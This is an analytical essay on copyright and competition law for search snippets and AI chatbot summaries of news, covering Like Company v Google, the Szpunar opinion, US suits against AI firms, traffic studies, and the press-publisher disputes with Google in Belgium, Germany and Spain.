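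| Generated summary | The old bridge is shut because one of its arches has cracked, and it should reopen in May. Meanwhile buses are using the ring road, so reaching the hospital takes 20 minutes longer. East-bank shopkeepers plan to seek compensation. | A few details, and the line about gossip |

The snippet copies 13 words and the extract copies 33. The summary never copies more than three words in a row, yet it gives the reader the least reason to open the story. It is also the hardest of the three to challenge under copyright, because almost everything it takes is fact.

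A different summary might read, "The bridge carried gossip and traffic alike for ninety years, until both came to a halt at noon." That sentence copies no more words in a row than the first summary did, but it uses the reporter's joke, which anyone who had read the story would recognise.

The snippet answers the question too, since it tells the searcher that the bridge is closed.

### The dolphins of Lake Balaton

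*Like Company v Google*, the first case about generative AI to reach the European Union's Court of Justice, is about a chatbot's summary of a news story. Like Company runs several Hungarian websites funded by advertising, including one about Lake Balaton that has no paywall. On 21 July 2023, the site reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake, which he said had been his dream for more than 20 years.

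At some later date a user asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarise the article. As Rijo recounts, Gemini described a special pool on the Tihany peninsula that would measure 25 metres by 15, with a depth of 5 metres and a capacity of 1,000 cubic metres. It added that critics feared the dolphins would not adapt and that the building work would harm the environment. None of this was in the article. The figures do not even agree with each other, because a full pool of that size would hold

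25 × 15 × 5 = 1,875 cubic metres

Like Company sued Google in Hungary for allegedly infringing its rights between 13 June 2023 and 31 May 2024. It relies on the press publishers' right and makes no claim under copyright. According to the law firm William Fry, the company argues that Gemini's answers replace visits to its site and so undermine its advertising income. Google replies that any similarity to the articles is incidental or due to hallucination, where a language model makes things up.

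In March 2025 the Hungarian court decided to send four questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Two concern whether training a model on press articles falls within the publisher's reproduction right, and whether the TDM exception permits it. The other two concern whether a chatbot's answers reproduce the articles or make them available to the public. The EU court's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025) describes the dispute as one over text "partially identical" to a publisher's website. That description fits the dolphin summary poorly, because much of the summary was not identical to anything on the site.

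The Court heard the case on 10 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Hong reports in Courthouse News that a judge pressed Google on whether models memorise text. Google's lawyer conceded that memorisation cannot be completely ruled out in statistical systems, but said there was no evidence that Gemini had reproduced specific articles.

### Szpunar's opinion

In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (3 November 2026), Maciej Szpunar, the Advocate General advising the Court, treats the training questions as hypothetical. Nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and he does not regard training as an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the right covers. He still concludes that the TDM exception generally permits training unless the publisher has opted out, but he warns that some of his views on hypothetical matters are provisional.

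This strengthens the legal case for training search ranking models. If training a chatbot counts as mining, it is hard to see why training a model that only sorts links would not. But broadly worded opt-outs might still cover search.

Szpunar then turned to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which Gemini uses to answer questions about the news. A commentary on the Dutch legal site IE-Forum complained that at the hearing he had used "training", "grounding" and "RAG" interchangeably. His written opinion keeps them apart. Retrieval is an online use, and the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026), a press release in Spanish, gives the two questions on which he thinks infringement of the reproduction right depends:

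1. Did the chatbot reach the article unlawfully, in particular by getting round an effective technical barrier such as a paywall?
2. Does the answer reuse the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original?

A yes to either question is enough. If recognisable expression of this kind appears systematically in the chatbot's answers, the provider generally also infringes the right of making available to the public.

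Under the second test, an answer fails if it recognisably reuses the way a story is told and also leaves the reader with no need for the original. An ordinary search snippet copies the story's words, but the reader usually still needs the rest. The factual summary of the bridge story may give readers all they need, but it does not reuse the reporter's way of telling it. An answer that gave all the facts and also retold the joke about gossip would fail.

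Like Company's own example probably passes both tests, which weakens the company's case. The article was free to read, and in Szpunar's view the summary did not appear to meet the conditions for infringement. Because Gemini invented part of the summary, it was less useful to readers but also took less from the publisher.

Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026) argue in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a study that Google funded, that the press publishers' right does not cover summaries that paraphrase an article within "very short extracts". Szpunar did not go that far. In his view, paraphrasing alone does not exempt an answer from the law. The difference may not matter for a one-line answer, but his view is more convincing for longer ones, because a close retelling can take much of a story without repeating its words.

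### What the opinion implies for ordinary search

Google argued that a publisher who leaves articles open to everyone implicitly consents to their use in chatbot answers. Szpunar rejected this argument, and in doing so made his most direct comparison with search. The competition scholar Schrepel (2026) quotes the passage in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*. Szpunar observes that bots that scrape sites for chatbots are not fundamentally different from those that index them for search, and that Google uses the same bots for both. Blocking them through robots.txt "may affect the display of the website concerned in search engines". A publisher may therefore leave its site open because it wants to appear in search results, so the site's openness is not evidence that the publisher agrees to anything else.

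That reasoning does not seem to endanger the German rulings that found implied consent to thumbnails in search results, because it assumes that publishers want search engines to index them. It does rule out extending that consent to a new product that uses the same crawler.

Szpunar would hold the chatbot's provider responsible, rather than the user who typed the question, if the infringing uses are inherent in the provider's business model or if the provider has not taken suitable measures to counter them credibly and effectively. Schrepel notes that Szpunar thought Google seemed to have such measures in place.

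Schrepel objects mainly to the opinion's economics. He counted 34 of its 239 points that make claims about the market, and 18 of those cite no source. He most doubts the claim that Szpunar's tests leave publishers "in a strong bargaining position" because chatbots need news. Schrepel argues that a publisher that blocks Google's crawler risks losing the search engine that brings most of its readers, whereas a chatbot that loses one publisher can use another.

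The first half of that reply is weaker for Google now that it lets sites opt out of Gemini's retrieval or its AI search features without blocking the search crawler. The second half still looks right, because any local paper can report that the bridge is closed, and Szpunar's second test would let a chatbot take that fact from any paper that still allowed it access.

Neither side in the public argument wants less indexing. Kitson (2026), in *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach*, reports that Google welcomed the passage on training and pointed to its controls for publishers. The European Publishers Council said that allowing a search engine to index an article is different from allowing AI answers that replace it.

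The opinion does not bind the Court, but the judges follow most such opinions. They had apparently not ruled by early December 2026. Once they do, the Hungarian court will still have to use their answers to decide who wins.

### The American copyright suits

American publishers have sued over AI summaries under both copyright and competition law. By early 2026, judges in the copyright cases had ruled only on whether claims could go forward. *The Missing Fair Use Argument in the Copyright Battle Over AI Summaries* (Diab, 2026) describes three such rulings, all from the federal trial court in New York.

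In April 2025 Judge Stein dismissed a claim by the Center for Investigative Reporting that summaries from ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot infringed its articles. He read roughly a dozen pages of the summaries and found that they differed from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure, and often listed the facts in bullet points. Six months later he let novelists, including George R. R. Martin, pursue a similar claim, because ChatGPT's summaries of Martin's books included their setting, plot and characters.

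The two results conflict less than they seem to, because anyone may repeat the facts in a news story, but Martin invented the events in his novels. Still, the second ruling may go too far. Sag objects that by the same reasoning, Wikipedia's many plot summaries would infringe. A search engine that showed a few lines of one in a snippet would then be copying an infringing text.

In November 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon refused to dismiss a case that Condé Nast and other publishers had brought against Cohere, which sells AI to businesses. Many of the disputed outputs were nearly identical to the publishers' articles, and one reproduced eight of the ten paragraphs of a *New Yorker* piece with very minor changes. On these facts the case resembles the one Meltwater lost in 2013 over its news excerpts, and a publisher could win it without any new law about generative AI.

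Dow Jones, Britannica and Merriam-Webster have sued the AI search company Perplexity. They say it copies their work into a retrieval database, reproduces it in answers that replace visits to their sites, and attributes invented statements to them. Perplexity has replied in blog posts that its agents fetch a page only when a person asks for something specific, and that it neither stores the text nor trains on it. Diab points out that fetching a page probably still involves copying it. He also thinks Perplexity has undermined its defence by promoting its product as a substitute for visiting the sources. As of February 2026, Perplexity had not filed a reply to these claims, and no American court had decided whether a summary that resembles its source can be fair use.

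### Diab's defence of summaries

Diab thinks it can. He wants courts to consider the whole tool instead of a single answer. Someone who reads a chatbot's summary of the bridge story can ask what a cracked arch means, ask for an explanation suited to a ten-year-old, or compare three newspapers' accounts. On this view, an AI answer starts a conversation and competes in a separate market for help with searching, not in the market for articles.

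He compares these tools to the video recorder. In 1984 the Supreme Court let Sony go on selling its Betamax machines, even though some buyers used them to infringe copyright, because the machines had substantial lawful uses. The comparison is fairly weak because Sony's customers did the copying, whereas an AI search company fetches the page and writes the answer itself. Perplexity insists that its agents act for users, perhaps to make its position more like Sony's. The comparison also faces a difficulty in New York, where the appeals court judged TVEyes' video clips separately from its search function. A court there could treat an AI tool's first answer separately from any conversation that follows.

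Diab accepts that his argument depends on how people use the tools. If summaries often closely resembled their sources and users often stopped at the first answer, he says, that would weigh strongly against fair use. The defence would be stronger if the answers mostly drew on facts or users kept asking questions.

### The American competition suits

Competition law gave publishers a way to challenge factual summaries, which copyright mostly permits. Penske Media, which publishes *Rolling Stone*, *Billboard* and *Variety*, sued Google on competition grounds in 2025. According to PPC Land, Penske argued that Google used its search monopoly to coerce publishers into supplying content for AI without payment. The Fashion Law's *Google Says AI Overviews Aren’t Anticompetitive in Bid to Dismiss PMC Suit* (2026) reports that Google said Penske was challenging lawful product improvements.

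On 30 September 2026 Judge Amit Mehta dismissed Penske's suit against Google, along with one by Chegg, an education company. He said the claims "fail to get out of the starting gate", according to a Reuters report quoted by Abu-Fadel (2026) in *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*. Rao (2026) explains in *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* that the judge thought the companies were relying on an "expectation" and not on an agreement with Google. That makes it harder to argue that the exchange of crawling for visitors is a legal bargain. Mehta did acknowledge harm to publishers, according to Montti (2026) in *Judge Acknowledges Publisher Harm But Dismisses Google Antitrust Claims*.

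He had dismissed a similar case by two small newspaper publishers in March. Mealey's *Judge Dismisses Publishers' AI Antitrust Tying Claims Against Google* (2026) reports that they had failed to show that Google's search engine was a separate product from AI Overviews or Gemini. They had to prove this because they accused Google of illegally tying one product to the other, so the ruling doesn't remove the distinction between search and generative AI in other areas of law. In copyright, a court can distinguish a link from a summary on the same page by what each takes from the source.

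### How much traffic the answers cost

Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) says that online media have lost traffic as AI summaries replace ordinary results. The best-known measurement comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, which in July 2025 published an analysis of browsing data that 900 American adults had agreed to share. In March 2025 they made 68,879 Google searches, 18 per cent of which produced an AI summary.

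| What users did | With an AI summary | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% of visits | 15% of visits |
| Clicked a link inside the summary | 1% of visits | Not applicable |
| Ended their browsing session | 26% of visits | 16% of visits |

The gap is large, but Pew did not run an experiment. Google tends to show summaries for questions, and users can answer some questions from a snippet without clicking. So part of the gap would probably exist even without summaries. An experiment that hid the summaries from a random half of users would be better evidence.

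Ahrefs, which sells software for improving search rankings, compared 150,000 search phrases that produced AI Overviews with 150,000 similar informational phrases that did not. It estimated that the click rate for the top result was 34.5 per cent lower when an overview appeared. In Pew's figures, the rate for ordinary results was 47 per cent lower. It makes sense that Ahrefs found a smaller difference, because it compared more similar searches.

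Google said Pew's study used a flawed methodology and an unrepresentative set of searches. It said it sent billions of clicks to websites every day and had seen no significant drop in overall traffic. In August 2025 its head of search, Liz Reid, wrote that total clicks to websites were "relatively stable" compared with a year earlier, but she did not publish the underlying figures.

Google and Pew may disagree less than they seem to. Suppose summaries caused the whole gap in Pew's data, and count the clicks on links inside them. Since only 18 per cent of searches had a summary, the fall in total clicks would be

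0.18 × (15 − 9) ÷ 15 = 7.2 per cent

A fall of that size could hurt a site that mostly answers questions, even if it didn't show in Google's totals because the number of searches was growing. Digital Content Next, a publishers' trade group, reported a median fall of 10 per cent in visits from Google search at 19 member companies over eight weeks in May and June 2025, compared with a year earlier. Its members have an interest in the result, and other things may have changed during the year, but the figure is about what one would expect. If half of all searches had a summary, the same calculation would give a fall of 20 per cent.

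These figures make one of Szpunar's premises look optimistic. According to Schrepel, he suggested that chatbot answers might foster synergy with the press instead of replacing it. But people clicked a cited link only once in a hundred visits, which sends little traffic to the cited sites. Pew studied Google's search page in America, though, not chatbots in Europe, and did not look only at news. The figures are also not encouraging for Diab, since more people stopped browsing after a page with a summary. They may have been satisfied, or their questions may have been quick to answer.

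### A rule aimed at answers

A rule like Szpunar's second test would barely affect ordinary search results. Search engines use both the keyword index and the trained ranking model to produce a list of links, and a short snippet seldom replaces the page. The exception is a page as short as the original page 1, which a snippet can show in full. If Google found the test too risky for news, it could stop writing answers about news and still show the links.

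His first test could apply to search more easily, because it depends on how a bot reached the article, not on what the service wrote. A search engine that bypassed a paywall to build its index would be doing what the chatbot did. Established search engines have little reason to do this, since publishers who want subscribers to find their articles can let the search engines' crawlers in.

The danger to ordinary search results would come from a rule based on lost visits. Even when there was no AI summary, people in Pew's study clicked an ordinary result on only 15 per cent of visits. On some of the other visits, they must have found what they wanted in a snippet. If a publisher could bring a claim whenever a reader learned a fact from the results page without clicking through, the snippet about the bridge would be as open to challenge as the AI summary.

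Legislators would also have to decide whether to cover quoted extracts. Google was answering questions with passages from web pages at the top of its results years before it added AI Overviews. A rule about "answers" would cover those passages, but a rule about "generated text" would not, even though the extract from the bridge story copies far more of the reporter's wording than the summary does.

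## What happened when copyright was enforced against search and news services

Courts and legislators in Belgium, Germany and Spain have tried to make search and news services ask permission or pay before showing newspaper extracts. Google and its smaller rivals responded in different ways, and economists have measured some of the results.

### Belgium

In March 2006 Copiepresse, which manages copyright for Belgium's French- and German-language newspapers, sued Google over two services. Google News showed the headlines, pictures and opening lines of the papers' articles. The "Cached" links in web search sometimes opened articles that a newspaper had since restricted to subscribers.

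Copiepresse also objected to indexing and wanted payment for it. Its head, Margaret Boribon, told Out-Law, a legal news site run by the law firm Pinsent Masons, that if Google wanted to index the papers "they need to ask".

Google failed to act on the summons, so nobody defended it at the first hearing. In September 2006 a Brussels judge ordered it to withdraw the papers' articles and photographs from its sites or pay €1 million a day. Google dropped the papers from web search as well as Google News. After a second hearing, in February 2007, the judge confirmed that Google News and the cached links infringed copyright but reduced the fine. Out-Law concluded in an editorial that day that every search engine should now get permission before copying a page or even a snippet.

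Google said it could keep indexing other publishers' sites unless they opted out, and search engines did not start asking for permission. The Belgian newspapers returned to web search later in 2007, according to Search Engine Land's *Belgian Papers Back In Google; Begin Using Standards For Blocking*. They had added the "noarchive" tag to their pages, which they could have done from the start. Google did not agree to pay them.

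On 5 May 2011, the Brussels Court of Appeal applied Belgian law to Google's use of the articles because Google was sending them to readers in Belgium. Google had wanted American law to apply because it had put the material on servers in the United States, as Laurent (2011) explains in *Copiepresse SCRL & alii v. Google Inc*. The court rejected Google's defence under the quotation exception, partly because Google added no analysis or comment. It also rejected the news reporting exception, because some articles stayed on Google News for more than 30 days and Google had had plenty of time to ask permission. Google also argued that the newspapers had consented by leaving out the "noarchive" tag, but the court disagreed because copyright requires permission in advance. A year earlier, Germany's highest civil court had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about thumbnails.

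The Belgian court's order was much narrower than its reasoning. It covered Google News and the visible cached links on google.be and google.com, with a penalty of €25,000 a day. It did not cover the copies Google keeps internally to run its search engine, because the publishers' complaint was about what readers could see. Under the court's view of consent, those copies could also have been unlawful, and Laurent calls the court's restraint wise.

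On Friday 15 July 2011 Google removed several of the newspapers, including *Le Soir* and *La Libre Belgique*, from its search results. Melvin reported in *Google: Belgian papers to appear in searches again* (2011) that the newspapers called this retaliation, while Google said the court order required it. The digital rights group EDRi wrote in *Belgium* (2011) that the removal went beyond the order, which seems right given Laurent's account of the order. By Monday Copiepresse had waived the penalties and the newspapers were back in the results. *La Libre* explained that publishers objected only to Google News, not to the search engine, a position far from the one Copiepresse held in 2006.

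The two sides settled in December 2012. Google said in *Partnering with Belgian news publishers* (2012) that it was not paying to include anyone's content, but it agreed to advertise in the newspapers. *Google and Belgian newspaper publishers reach an agreement over Google News* (Rosati, 2012) cites press reports that the deal was worth about €5 million, or 2 to 3 per cent of the newspapers' turnover.

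### Germany

Germany's parliament deliberately targeted search engines with a law that took effect on 1 August 2013. The law, a forerunner of the EU press publishers' right, let publishers control who made their articles available to the public for commercial purposes. The right expired one year after publication and did not cover "individual words or very short text excerpts". Publishers could use it only against commercial search engines and similar services, according to the law's text as quoted in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *VG Media v Google* (2019). The right applied to showing articles to people, so it gave publishers no new control over the copying needed to build an index.

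In June 2014, VG Media, a collecting society for about 200 publishers, began proceedings to make Google pay. In response, Google asked the publishers to let it show snippets and preview images for free (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2016). On 23 October, it cut search results for publishers that had not consented down to a headline and a link.

VG Media soon gave Google a free licence. Axel Springer, which publishes *Bild* and *Die Welt*, held out for two weeks before giving in. According to Springer's figures, reported by Nieman Lab, its traffic from Google's search results fell by 40 per cent in those two weeks, and its traffic from Google News fell by 80 per cent. Springer had a reason to want large figures, as it said it had used the two weeks to document Google's "abuse of its dominant position", according to Softpedia's *German Publisher Axel Springer Finally Agrees to Let Google Use Snippets*.

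The economists Calzada and Gil measured total visits instead. In *What Do News Aggregators Do?* they find that visits to Springer's sites fell by 8 per cent, and that there was no significant change across all the outlets that had refused consent. Their result is compatible with Springer's, because many readers reach a newspaper without Google. If a fifth of Springer's visits came from Google search, for example, losing 40 per cent of them would reduce the total by

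0.20 × 0.40 = 8 per cent

Springer's pages had stayed in the index and the links still worked, but losing the snippets and pictures was enough to reduce visits. This counts against the argument that ordinary snippets replace articles, because if they did, shorter extracts should have brought Springer more visits.

VG Media also asked Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, to make Google show the snippets, but the authority refused. According to Communia (2015), it reasoned that even a dominant search engine may show results without snippets if it does not want to buy a licence for them. But the authority warned that removing a publisher's site from the results completely could break competition law. Google would have run that risk if it had removed German newspapers as it removed the Belgian ones in July 2011.

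Smaller services fared worse than Google, which had over 90 per cent of the German search market, according to *Google removes news snippets in Germany legal fight* (2014). VG Media gave its free licence to Google alone and kept its claims against everyone else. Bitkom's *Ancillary Copyright for Publishers* (2015) reports that the web portal operators Deutsche Telekom and 1&1 hid the affected publishers' results entirely. It also names nine smaller services that cut back or closed as a precaution. One of them, the search engine Unbubble, hid the snippets and checked VG Media's membership list daily for new names. The founder of another search start-up, Tersee, said a lawsuit would have bankrupted the company whether it won or lost.

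Bitkom represents technology companies and opposed the law, and it does not say how many of the nine closed. Still, the details are believable. If Unbubble's daily check took 15 minutes of somebody's time at €40 an hour, it would have cost

0.25 × €40 × 365 = €3,650 a year

which even a small company might manage. The more serious problem was that nobody knew how long a "very short" excerpt could be, and only a large company could afford to find out in court.

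In September 2019 the Court of Justice held that the German courts had to disregard the provision because Germany had not notified the European Commission of the draft. By then, small companies had spent years adapting to the provision.

### Spain

Spain's parliament passed a law in 2014 that gave publishers an "inalienable" right to fees for extracts, in the words of Dunya News' *Germany's top publisher bows to Google in news licensing row*. Unlike German publishers, Spanish publishers therefore could not waive payment to appear in Google News. Google closed its Spanish news service on 16 December 2014, shortly before the law took effect. Yahoo and Microsoft's Bing also shut theirs. Google's web search remained open and kept sending readers to newspapers. Google News returned in June 2022, after Spain had changed its law to implement the EU directive and let publishers negotiate their own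 terms.

The closure gave researchers a chance to measure what Google News had been doing for publishers. Athey, Mobius and Pal (2021), in *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption*, used browsing records from more than 100,000 people in Spain who used Microsoft products and had agreed to share their data. An earlier version by Athey, Mobius and Pal (2017) sets out the method in detail:

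1. They picked out people who had used Google News before it closed.
2. They matched each one with somebody who had never used it but who read the same amount and kinds of news after 7 January 2015, when both had to find news without it. This gave them 2,317 pairs.
3. They compared what the two groups had read before the closure.

The reasoning is that two people who read similar news when they have the same ways of finding it probably have the same tastes, so any difference in their reading while one still had Google News should be due to Google News. Matching people on their earlier reading is more usual, but it would have paired people who were then finding news in different ways.

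Before the closure, the Google News users looked at 19.7 per cent more news pages than their matches, counting Google News's own pages. Without those pages, the difference was 9.6 per cent. It varied a great deal by type of page and size of publisher:

| Extra page views by Google News users | All publishers | 20 largest | Smaller publishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pages | 9.6% | 2.2% (not significant) | 26.3% |
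| Articles | 28.8% | 20.1% | 44.6% |
| Front pages and similar | −8.5% | −13.7% | 4.6% (not significant) |

Google News sent people straight to articles, so they saw fewer of the large papers' front pages, where newspapers earn much of their advertising revenue. The larger papers, which had led the campaign for the law, may even have gained from the closure. Small publishers lost readers who would not have found them otherwise.

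The data cover only Microsoft's users on desktop computers, who did less than half of the news reading on PCs. The method also assumes that using Google News left no lasting habits. Athey and colleagues cite as support Calzada and Gil's study of the same closure, which used total visits to each site and found a fall of 8 to 14 per cent, larger for small outlets. Both studies found that publishers lost visits, but their estimates agree less well than they appear to, because the 9.6 per cent applies only to people who used Google News, whereas Calzada and Gil counted everyone's visits. Unless Google News users did most of the country's news reading, either Calzada and Gil's estimate is probably too high or the 9.6 per cent is too low.

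An American study reached a similar conclusion. The Associated Press's articles disappeared from Google News for about seven weeks during a contract dispute. Chiou and Tucker compared Google News users with users of Yahoo News, which kept the articles, and found that 28 per cent fewer Google News users went on to visit news sites.

### Google's removal test

While those studies measured publishers' losses, Google ran a test from 14 November 2024 to 31 January 2025 to see what it would lose without publishers. It removed 13,409 web domains belonging to European press publishers from Search, Google News and Discover (its feed of suggested articles) for 1 per cent of its users in eight EU countries. Another 1 per cent saw the usual results, and Google did not tell users which group they were in.

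Google had planned to include France. A Paris court ordered it not to, at the request of a magazine publishers' association, and threatened three Google companies with fines of €300,000 each, according to The Jakarta Post's *France court orders Google to halt new news search scheme* (2024).

Liu (2025), in *EU 2025 Report on the value of news content*, gives Google's results for the last four weeks. The ranges in the last column allow for chance:

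| Measure | Change without European news | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Daily users of web search | −0.77% | −0.97% to −0.58% |
| Daily users of Discover | −5.47% | −5.77% to −5.16% |
| Search advertising revenue | +0.02% | −0.48% to +0.52% |
| Discover advertising revenue | −2.03% | −3.16% to −0.91% |
| All Google advertising, weighted by profit margin | −0.03% | −0.49% to +0.43% |

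Google lost a few searchers but no measurable search revenue, probably because people looking for news seldom click on advertisements. Google says fewer than 2 per cent of searches are for news and that it makes no money on the vast majority of those.

The finding of no "measurable" loss does not rule out a loss. For every €1 billion of search advertising, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of €4.8 million to a gain of €5.2 million. The number of people using Discover was still falling when the test ended, and Liu estimates that it would have levelled off 7.3 per cent lower.

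Publishers and their advisers attacked the test as soon as it came out. *Google news revenue research ‘self serving’, ‘pure propaganda’ say industry experts* (Maher, 2025) quotes Thomas Höppner, a lawyer for British publishers who are suing Google. He argues that users who have relied on a near-monopoly for 20 years will not switch within ten weeks, especially if nobody tells them that anything is missing. David Buttle, a consultant who used to work for the *Financial Times*, thinks that counting daily users instead of searches understated the effect. He adds that Google gains from the data it collects about readers. Others pointed out that Google had removed only European publishers. Infobae, an Argentine news site, was among the sites that gained the most clicks, so some Spanish users were evidently still reading news.

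Google replied that it had measured revenue across its business, not just in search, and that an outside firm had checked the work. Liu (2025), in *Our experiment on the value of European news content*, says that the firm, Coalfire, confirmed the set-up and the calculations. This is evidence against the accusation that Google made up the numbers, but it does not answer Höppner's objection to the experiment's design.

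The test probably gives a fair estimate of how much advertising revenue Google would lose in the short run if it quietly dropped European newspapers for a few users. It cannot show what would happen if Google dropped them for everyone, because the newspapers would report it and rival search engines would advertise that they still had the news.

Even so, the result helps explain why publishers in Belgium and Germany gave in so quickly. Among the users in the test, clicks from web search to the removed sites fell by 97 per cent, while Google's search revenue did not measurably change.

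### From showing news to training on it

This evidence does not support the strongest warning, that stricter copyright would make search engines illegal. Google's web search stayed open in all three countries. The Belgian judges rejected nearly every defence Google offered, but they did not act against its internal copies. The more moderate warning is that search would become riskier for small companies. The best evidence for it in this debate comes from Germany, although an opponent of the law supplied part of that evidence. The German case also gives some support to the claim that licensing entrenches large firms, because Google got a free licence there while small firms got none.

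Paid licensing is possible too, at least where a regulator pushes for it. When France adopted the EU press publishers' right in 2019, Google again demanded free licences, but this time publishers complained to the competition authority, as Wolters Kluwer's *Google and the French neighbouring rights saga* describes. Google later agreed to pay some of them. Liu reports that by March 2025 it had agreements covering more than 4,400 publications in 24 EU countries. But newspapers are few and well organised compared with the owners of the other sites a crawler visits.

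The comparison with AI training is weaker than it looks, because nearly all of these disputes were about what readers saw. Google complied within days by changing its results pages. If a court ruled against a trained ranking model, the company might have to retrain it without the disputed pages, which would take longer and cost more.

Publishers would also be under less pressure to give in over training. Suppose the newspaper in the bridge example refused to let Google train its ranking model on page 1. Google could leave the page out of the next training run and still index it, show its snippet and rank it, because the model could learn the same things from other sites. The newspaper would lose no readers, so it would have no reason to back down after two weeks as Springer did. Google could threaten to remove the newspaper's pages from search altogether, but the Bundeskartellamt's warning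 suggests that competition law might prevent that. Google would therefore find it harder to get free licences for training than it did to get the one that restored Springer's snippets in Germany.

One newspaper's refusal would hardly matter to the model. If thousands of sites refused, Google would still have its records of what people search for and click on, which it already uses in ranking. A company in Tersee's position would have few such records and depend more on the text of the pages. It would also have little to offer publishers in return for permission, because it could not yet send them many readers.
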